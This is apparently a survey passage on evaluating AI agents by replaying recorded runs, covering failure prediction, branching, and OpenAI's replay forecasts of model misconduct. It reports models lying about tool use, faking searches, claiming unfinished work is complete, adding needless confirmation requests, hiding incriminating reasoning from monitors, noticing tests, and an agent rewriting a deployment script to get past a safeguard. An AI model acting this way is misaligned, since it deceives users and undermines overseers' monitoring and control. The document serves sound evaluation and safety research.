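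The formula always fits the data used to calculate its rates, because it only counts the tasks that changed. Rates from a small trial are useful only if they hold for later tasks. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with each task run live both with and without the intervention. In their pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed about 89% of the time without the intervention. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is above 82%, the pilot predicted a gain, which is 4.7 points by the formula. On all 202 tasks, rollback with raw probabilities gained 2.1 points and warnings gained 2.8.

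The pilot got the direction right, but with little margin. Its percentages match 150 runs with 16 successes, nine of which the intervention turned into failures. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the disruption rate runs from about 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold between 71% and 87%. This problem is hard to avoid because the formula favours intervening when the agent rarely succeeds, which is also when a pilot contains few successes from which to estimate δ.

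The 2.8-point gain also comes from the best of four variants. If its p-value of 0.014 is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold that a correction for four comparisons would set. Vasudev and colleagues themselves treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction.

Without control branches, both rates also count tasks whose results changed by chance. Chance recoveries and chance disruptions are equally common on average, so they cancel out in the net change, but they make both ρ and δ overstate the intervention's effects.

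### Hard tasks and failing runs

A critic with a high AUROC may not even be able to detect when a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from the Django software project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

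The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. In one pair it is the other way round. The remaining 18 pairs come from the same task and tie, so each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives every attempt at a task the same score.

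In general, the pooled figure is a weighted average,

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_across,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same agent and task. In the example w is 18%, but in large benchmarks it is tiny. Across the main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. On 80,036 recorded coding runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of each agent on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.5. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had a within-task AUROC of 0.54.

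Several published monitors and probes of models' internal states did no better early in a run, with most within-task results between 0.50 and 0.55. Prediction improved later in the run and was easier for weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, but that critic's AUROC of 0.94 was also calculated across different tasks and agents, so part of it may reflect which questions were hard.

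Replay can also leak information that a live monitor would not have. Some studies test a monitor after the first quarter of each run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run ends. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of the run. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

Task difficulty is still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt first. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by drawing recorded runs at random under a fixed token budget, counting only the tokens an aborted run used before it stopped. Replay suits this test because stopping a run requires no new response from the model or its tools. A policy that prioritised tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved far more than one that took them in turn. Adding a monitor to abort bad runs early lowered the average number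 of tasks solved, out of 250, by 0.6 to 4.2, but every interval included zero. In simulations, aborting began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

### What deleting a step measures

In these studies of failure prediction, the label was the outcome of a real run. Replay can also produce labels for single steps. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, label a step by deleting it from the record and replaying the rest with a fixed, deterministic function. The step's importance is

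Δ(t) = D(t) + λₛ · dₛ(t) + λₗ · dₗ(t),

where D is the change in the final outcome, dₛ the change in the system's state, dₗ the change in the labels of the trajectory, and the two λs are weights.

A replay function might approve a refund only when the record contains the policy. Deleting the policy lookup from the recorded lamp refund then changes the outcome from pass to fail, so the lookup gets a high score. A live agent might fetch the missing policy again, which would add only a few seconds. The label therefore describes how much the replay function depends on the step, which may differ from how much a live agent would depend on it.

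Deleting one step at a time can also underrate information that appears more than once. If the agent looked up the policy twice, removing either lookup changes nothing, so both get a low score even though the refund depends on having at least one.

Replaying every deletion takes a lot of compute, so Cha and colleagues trained a predictor to guess the labels from 13 features, such as a step's position in the network of messages. The training data came from 163,815 steps, mostly in traces that they built from existing question-answering, summarising and programming datasets. With five guesses per trace, the predictor found 93% of the important steps in types of trace absent from its training data, compared with 73% for their earlier linear version.

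They also tested their approach on traces written by a live model, Qwen3-1.7B. The rank correlation between predicted and replayed importance averaged 0.55, compared with 0.29 for a simple measure of how central a step is in the network. This is encouraging because real traces are messier than constructed ones. But the labels for these traces still came from the deletion procedure, so the correlation measures how well the predictor predicts the replay results. They did not check whether a live agent would have failed without the steps the predictor picked.

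Cha and colleagues say that their labels depend on the chosen intervention, and that correcting or swapping a step instead of deleting it would give different labels. They don't claim that the results carry over to production systems or to replays with random variation, that their predictor always beats the simple centrality measure, or that full replay is unnecessary when a developer has the resources for it. In a separate test on failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error, a similar method identified the marked step in 37% of automatically generated traces and 24% of handwritten ones. But they trained a new model on the human labels for that test, so it doesn't show whether deletion labels agree with people's judgement.

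*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses branching to obtain labels closer to live behaviour. The agent finishes the task twice from a chosen decision, once after the action it took and once after an alternative. The difference between the two final scores is the label, which the method uses to correct a prediction that takes less compute. Because the agent completes both branches, the label reflects the agent's ability to recover from a missing lookup. As with other uses of branching, the label still depends on replay fidelity and is affected by chance.

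### Simulated stopping, then live training

Replay labels are most useful as a first filter, when a developer can test the candidates that pass in live runs. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) used them this way to save computation in reinforcement learning. The training method was GRPO, in which a model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the others'. Gill and colleagues built a predictor that compares an unfinished attempt with labelled runs of the same task. If the predicted chance of success rises above a threshold such as 0.8, or falls below one such as 0.2, the attempt stops and the predicted outcome becomes its reward.

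Live training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first simulated early stopping on completed attempts from three ordinary training runs. The full attempts and true rewards were known, so the replay could show how much computation each threshold would have saved and how often the predicted reward would have been wrong. When stopped attempts got the right reward 84% of the time, a predictor using labelled examples collected before training saved 47.5% of the computation. Using examples gathered during training saved only 24.5%, because the predictor had to wait for them.

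The simulation could not show how well a model would learn from predicted rewards, because a wrong reward changes the model, and the changed model makes different attempts that the recordings don't contain. Gill and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B live on customer-service tasks, with three runs per setting.

| Source of labelled examples | Threshold | Attempts always finished | Computation saved | Test success |
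|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | None | 16 of 16 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Current training run | 0.8 | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Current training run | 0.7 | 0 of 16 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.8 | 0 of 16 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Collected beforehand | 0.7 | 0 of 16 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

As the simulation had predicted, examples collected beforehand saved more computation in live runs than examples from the current run. At a threshold of 0.7 with no attempts exempt from stopping, they saved 63.0%, against 35.5%. But the setting that saved the most also produced the weakest model. It kept only about half of ordinary training's improvement over the 20.8% of test tasks that Qwen3-8B solved before training. The setting that saved 47.3% kept 78% of that improvement. Gill and colleagues point out that its test success was within one standard deviation of ordinary training, but with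 three runs each, the three-point difference could be a real loss or chance.

### The same winner at 90% and at 20%

A filter only has to rank candidates correctly, but as with step scores, the ranking does not give their success rates. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* for the choice between two ways of recovering from a failed step. Suppose the two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time in one setting, and 20% and 10% in another. If a developer records only which action is ahead after each round, winners and ties follow the same pattern in both settings, however many rounds there are.

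The proof swaps the two actions' results in each round and then reverses them, so that successes become failures and failures become successes. If only the first action succeeded in a round, it is still the only one to succeed. If both succeeded, both now fail. The first action's lead over the second stays the same, but success rates of 90% and 80% become 20% and 10%.

Xu and colleagues then restored 12 saved states from failed runs and had three models continue live from each, using three recovery actions with eight attempts apiece. They compared separate batches of attempts to see whether the same actions came out on top, a common check that a benchmark's results are stable. With one attempt per action, batches from GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. Every agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed. (More than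 half of all 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the low success rate partly reflects the setup.)

When models and actions were chosen by how well the batches agreed, 1.3% of new attempts succeeded, compared with 6.5% when they were chosen by average outcome. Agreement can also fall while performance stays the same. In a set of planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra's batches agreed 40.4% of the time with one attempt per action and 8.3% with four, because the extra attempts broke ties. The chosen actions succeeded about 76% of the time in both cases.

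## Judging an agent's conduct from replayed conversations

An agent can complete its task and still behave badly. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the 40 dollars for the lamp but falsely tells the customer that it has reported the damage to the courier. The ledger is correct, so a grader that checks only the ledger passes the run. A *conduct label* instead marks whether the agent was honest, followed the rules and took reasonable care.

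Regrading last month's transcripts for honesty shows only how honest last month's agent was. To learn about the model that will replace it, the shop has to give that model the old conversations up to some point and let it write the next message. The labels then describe the new model's behaviour, but in situations the old model helped create.

Let q(h) be the probability that a new model X misbehaves in its next message after the history h. Replaying conversations from an old model Y estimates

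r(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · q(h), summed over all histories h,

where D_Y(h) is the share of Y's conversations that reach h. The live rate, r(X), is the same sum with D_X, the shares in conversations that X itself would have. Even with a perfect grader, the two rates can differ if X leads its users into different conversations.

### Real conversations with a new ending

OpenAI uses this method to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Three of its researchers published an early version, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) refined that version's list of misaligned behaviours and compared forecasts with live rates for several models.

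Researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write one reply. GPT-5 then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. For the misaligned behaviours, GPT-5 also read the model's private reasoning, which can show that a claim was knowingly false. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations but excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

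After release, Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. The forecast and the outcome are therefore both based on what the graders flagged. A lie the graders can't recognise is missing from both, so close agreement doesn't show that either rate is right.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 was the best test, because Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the replay software and replaced the forecasts in April. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

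| Conduct | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. Replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

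Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation across the 20 categories was 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume GPT-5.2's rates will continue. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

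Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this no-change forecast, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where rates changed most, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because developers mainly want warning of large changes. However, nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

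Replay had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual safety test, which uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For large changes in forbidden content, replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in seven. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

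In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. This is their only example of finding a new kind of misconduct through replay, and they call it limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2.

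To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which plays the same role as a control branch. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The ratio r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) measures the effect of starting from another model's conversations. The ratio r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) measures how far the replay software departs from the live service. Most of the largest errors came from the software. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that their replays generated text through a different system from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this mismatch.

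The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on which conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, though the replays still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Outside researchers could therefore use public data to compare models roughly, but not to estimate rates reliably. Even in recent logs, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next.

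OpenAI has published forecasts for later models, but fewer checks of their accuracy. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and acknowledges that some estimates had significant biases. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed the software so much by the next release that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

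A chatbot's misconduct is mostly in what it writes, but a coding agent can delete files or use a password without permission. OpenAI therefore also replays its own employees' coding tasks. The new model continues from a recorded point, with another model simulating any tools that would interact with real systems. A monitor rates misconduct from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

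Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, replay indicated that it would take such severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. This is a useful success, but an easier test than the GPT-5.4 forecasts, because some of the replayed tasks came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly continuing work much like its own.

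OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. If each flag were equally likely to come from either model, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 10,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some of the drop in measured misconduct from Sol to Astra could be misconduct that became harder to detect. The monitor judges misconduct largely from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This is more of a worry for deception than for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without the reasoning.

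### Messages the model did not write

In a replay, the new model receives the old model's messages as if they were its own earlier turns. If it detects that they are not, it may behave differently than it would in its own conversation.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect text that was inserted into their side of a conversation. The researchers asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. When asked whether any of its text came from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said so in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never made this claim about text it had written itself.

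A model can also abandon the inserted position without noticing that the text is foreign. When text was inserted into its visible reasoning, Opus returned to its usual answer 49% of the time. Across models, noticing the insertion was almost unrelated to returning to the usual answer, with a correlation of 0.08. A mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

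This complicates a common test of conduct, in which a model receives a transcript of an agent that has begun to do something seriously wrong. Suppose the old agent has already lied to the lamp's owner about the courier, and the new model corrects the lie. The new model may be honest enough to correct its own lies, or it may correct this one only because it thinks another model told it. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written such transcripts, it denied writing 88% of them. However, they had no transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had written, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny its own. It could plausibly do so, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs on a set of coding tasks.

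Models rarely mention unprompted that a conversation has been altered. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the replacement, although several models could identify replaced turns well above chance when asked. Some of the clues were accidentally introduced by the test software. For example, one program had inserted hidden formatting tags into recorded messages, and Opus cited them as evidence.

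A model may also react to text it didn't write without saying so. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Across several families of open models, entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text than when it continued other text. When five models read each other's answers to the same questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. They did not measure conduct, but if a new model chooses its words less predictably after another model's messages, replay could change how often it does something unusual, including something bad.

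### Suspecting a test

Ordinary safety tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. However, GPT-5.2 had written both the replayed replies and the conversations before them, so this result doesn't show whether a new model would detect that an older model wrote the earlier messages.

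In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, GPT-5.4 continued conversations recorded with GPT-5.2. In its reasoning, it mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in live use. For chat, then, having a closely related model's messages in the conversation made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested.

Replays of coding work are less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, done by several models. When a judge model was shown a real run and a replay and had to pick the real one, it wrongly picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model had expressed suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that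 suspicion explains Astra's better record, though a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

Researchers at OpenAI report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. This awareness does not necessarily improve behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case where testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. A model may therefore seem more careful than it is if the replay looks like an exam, or more reckless if the replay looks like a harmless simulation.

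### A thousand clean replays

Serious misconduct is rare, so a replay test will often find none. If a model misbehaves with probability p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean replays, the upper limit on the agent's deception rate is 0.3%. A shop's agent that handles 10,000 complaints a month could still deceive 30 customers a month. The shop would need about 300,000 clean replays to lower the limit to one in 100,000.

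The replays have to start from different conversations. Suppose one complaint in 100 contains something that always leads the new agent to lie. If the shop replays 100 complaints ten times each, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the trigger and the shop misses the problem. With 1,000 different complaints, it would almost certainly find it.

The limit also assumes that the grader catches every case. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 on real transcripts that people had labelled. It caught 97.6% of the clearly severe cases but 69% of the borderline ones. If a grader misses 31% of cases, the limit after 1,000 clean replays is 0.43% instead of 0.3%.

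Ruling out misconduct that nobody has thought of takes more data. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live conversations for new kinds of misconduct and found none. Assuming that the search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten unknown kinds, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above 2.9 in 100,000. With a perfect grader, finding no cases of a single known behaviour in the same number of conversations would give a limit of 0.4 in 100,000. Neither limit is low enough for catastrophic failures, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

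These limits apply only to situations like those in the log. Suppose the old agent never opened the payment service's settings, but the new one sometimes opens them and finds a password. No recorded prefix contains the password, so replaying single messages cannot show whether the new agent would misuse it later. If 2% of the new agent's live situations are of kinds missing from the log, it might misbehave in all of them, which is the same assumption behind the worst-case range for rewards. A thousand clean replays are then compatible with a live misbehaviour rate of up to 2.3%, almost eight times the limit for recorded situations.

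Longer continuations reduce this gap. In OpenAI's coding replays, one turn can include many tool calls, so a model's own actions can create problems during the replay. In one replay, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. When a safeguard blocked this, Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy. In preliminary experiments on chat, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but this may not hold for agents that work for hours. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and concluded that tests should match the length of real runs as well as their mix of tasks.

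## Combining replay with live runs

A developer who can do only a few live runs has to decide where they will be most useful. Three designs replay most of a test, and each uses live computation to answer a different question.

| Design | What runs live | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-point replay | The changed code, and any other points the developer chooses | Would this change have stopped a recorded failure? |
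| Branching | Everything after a chosen step, several times with a change and several times without | How does the change affect the rest of the run? |
| Replay with a live subsample | Whole runs on randomly chosen tasks | How often does this agent succeed live? |

### Running only the changed code

Chawla and Koul built their tool, Chronicle, around cut-point replay. To test a change, the developer lists the marked points that should run live, and Chronicle plays back the rest. It numbers repeated passes through a point, so the third model call there receives the third saved answer.

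In one of the six recorded failures, the refund amount came from the order number. The developer replays the model's refund request and runs the refund tool live, so the old request reaches the new code. The test passes if the new code blocks the $4,417 payment. In another failure, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the tool sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The others include a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file.

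In all six cases, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so this result mainly shows that the mechanism works.

Their mutation study is a harder test. They made 192 small changes (mutants) to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least", and checked whether the tests caught them. Cut-point tests caught 51. Tests that played back every point caught none, because the tool's code never ran. Of the 141 mutants that cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. No missed mutant let the recorded unsafe action through.

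A single recording still tests only one input. If someone raised the refund cap from 100 to 4,000 dollars, the tool would still block a refund of 4,417 dollars and the test would pass, even though a customer could now receive 3,900 dollars for a lamp.

The model calls in this benchmark were simulated, including those that ran live after the tool, so the study doesn't show how a real model would react to a blocked refund. A real model might apologise to the customer or split the 4,417 dollars into 45 refunds below the cap. Chronicle stops with an error if a run reaches a played-back point more or fewer times than the original did. This check doesn't cover points that run live, and it doesn't detect calls made in a different order.

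Cut-point replay suits a tool guard because the guard's decision depends on the request it receives, and the recording contains the request that caused the harm. A new model, however, has to write its own requests, so the remaining recorded responses may not match them.

### Branching, step by step

Branching can test a change that affects what the agent does next. The developer restores the state before a chosen step and checks that it matches the original. The developer then continues the run from that state several times with the change and several times without it. The difference in average reward estimates the effect of the change from that state onward.

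Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to test how well models diagnose other agents' failures. The agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and may replace one action. The program re-executes the recorded actions up to that point and requires every observation to match byte for byte. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action, and the score is

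effect = (successes with the replacement) / 5 − (successes with the original action) / 5.

The control runs turned out to be necessary. Canale and Soulis started with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had also failed in most fresh attempts. When they restarted these runs just before the first irreversible action and changed nothing, 16 succeeded in at least two of five continuations. Of 65 runs recorded as successes, 24 succeeded in at most three of five continuations. They excluded these unstable runs, but a developer who restarts failed runs after an edit, without controls, would credit the edit with some recoveries that happened by chance.

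Five continuations per arm give a rough result for a single run, with a standard error of up to 0.32. Averaging over the 62 failures that remained reduces this source of error to at most 0.04. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A model that diagnoses finished runs well may still supervise live ones poorly. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they unfolded and replace at most one action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five as a live supervisor.

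### Checking the restored state

Restored copies can agree with each other and still differ from the original run, as in Liu and Lu's replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed program in place of the model. They restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

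The original run had already used part of its sequence of random numbers, while the copies started the sequence from the beginning. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to continue an unedited copy alongside the original run and report how often the two agree. None of the methods for diagnosing failures that they reviewed reported such a rate. (Gonuguntla did report one for the return codes of replayed commands.)

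To explain why one particular run failed, a developer needs the same tool failures at the same moments, but estimating a change's average effect only requires failures to be equally likely with and without the change. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final grade never differed, though a real model might have reacted differently to the failures.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Researchers have used branching to study *context compaction*. An agent's history can outgrow the amount of text its model can read, so a program replaces the older messages with a summary. Comparing whole runs with and without summaries can't show which summary caused harm, because a run may contain several summaries and runs also vary by chance. Branching can test each summary separately by continuing from the same state with either the full history or the summary.

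In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined replay with live execution at 590 points in AppWorld runs. They ran 4,640 continuations of at most five actions each. On their first action alone, agents that received a summary made about 11 more failed calls per 100 continuations.

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reanalyses these data and describes one case in which the agent was collecting payment requests. After compaction, four of five continuations tried to use variables that the summary described, got an error because the variables did not exist, and fetched the requests again. None of the five continuations with the full history made this mistake.

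Summaries increased the number of failed or repeated calls at 344 of the 590 points. The average increase was 0.35 calls over the first three actions. Results for single points are unreliable because each is based on only three to five continuations per arm. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp split the continuations at each point in half, the effects measured in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.40.

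A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested 197 summaries by running nine continuations per arm to the end of the task. Of the 67 summaries in failed runs, 20 lowered the success rate, four raised it and 43 left it unchanged. Another 27 harmful summaries came from successful runs. The outcome of a run is therefore a poor label for the summaries in it.

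Some of these effects are noise, since with only nine runs per arm, a harmless summary can look harmful. But chance doesn't easily explain why 20 summaries in failed runs lowered success and only four raised it. Eleven summaries lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Even if every continuation had a 50% chance of success, chance alone would produce only about three such drops among 197 summaries.

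Min and colleagues also prove that the effects of separate summaries add up to the total effect on the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with its full history, 85% after one summary with no later compaction, and 60% after a second summary. The losses of 5 and 25 points add up to the total loss of 30. They add up because each summary's effect is measured from the states that earlier summaries led to. A better summarising prompt would lead to different states, so Min and colleagues used the branches to improve the prompt but tested the new versions on whole tasks.

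### Finding the step that caused a failure

Branching can also test an explanation of a failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first reviewed 29 failed runs in which human annotators had marked the decisive mistake. They found the marked step doubtful in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error.

In Ma and colleagues' method, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the instruction or plan at that step. The system keeps everything before the edit and runs live from there. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. A run that still fails refutes the guess only if the agents followed the edited instruction. Ma and colleagues could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of the guesses, depending on the tasks.

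A run can also succeed after an edit by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 536 failures of multi-agent systems. When the whole system was restarted, it failed in the same way 68% of the time. This rose to 81% when the recorded steps before the mistake were replayed and only the rest ran live. Most of the restarts that didn't repeat the original failure probably failed in a different way, since the best method that restarted the whole task solved only 6.9% of the tasks in up to three attempts. One targeted correction at a suspicious step solved 20.1%.

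In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the decisive step without proposing a correction. The method keeps the actions before a step, then has the same model choose that step again and continue from there, many times. If the failure rate falls, the earlier actions had not settled the outcome.

The effect of redrawing a step is hard to attribute to that step because the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose a lamp refund failed because the agent paid the wrong amount, an error it makes 40% of the time regardless of its earlier steps. Redrawing the order lookup lowers the failure rate from 100% to 40%, although the lookup was harmless. Redrawing the policy lookup or the payment has the same effect, while redrawing the closing message has none. Shah therefore picks the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which here is the payment. With too few continuations,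 this rule can miss a late step with a small effect and pick an earlier one.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.3. In a run where both did, the failure rate is 1 if both steps stay as they were, 0.3 if the agent redraws one of them and 0.09 if it redraws both. The total effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. But redrawing either step alone lowers the failure rate by 0.7, and these two effects add up to 1.4. The *Shapley value* resolves this by averaging a step's effect over the cases where the other step is kept and where it is redrawn:

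½ · [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455 for each step.

The two values add up to 0.91. In a simulation with this structure, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. This confirms the calculation, but Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial models like this one, where the right answer is known.

### Correcting replay scores with a few live runs

Branches measure the effect of a change at a chosen step. To estimate how often an agent succeeds overall, a developer can instead use a few complete live runs to correct a large set of replay scores.

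Suppose the shop has replay scores for N tasks. It picks n of them at random and runs the agent live on each. Let fᵢ be the replay score on task i and yᵢ the live result. The corrected estimate is

v̂ = (average of fᵢ over all N tasks) + (average of yᵢ − fᵢ over the n live tasks).

Because the shop chose the live tasks at random, their average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average difference over all the tasks. Adding it removes the bias of the replay, however large that bias is. The standard error is about

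√(s_d² / n + s_f² / N),

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and s_f that of the replay scores.

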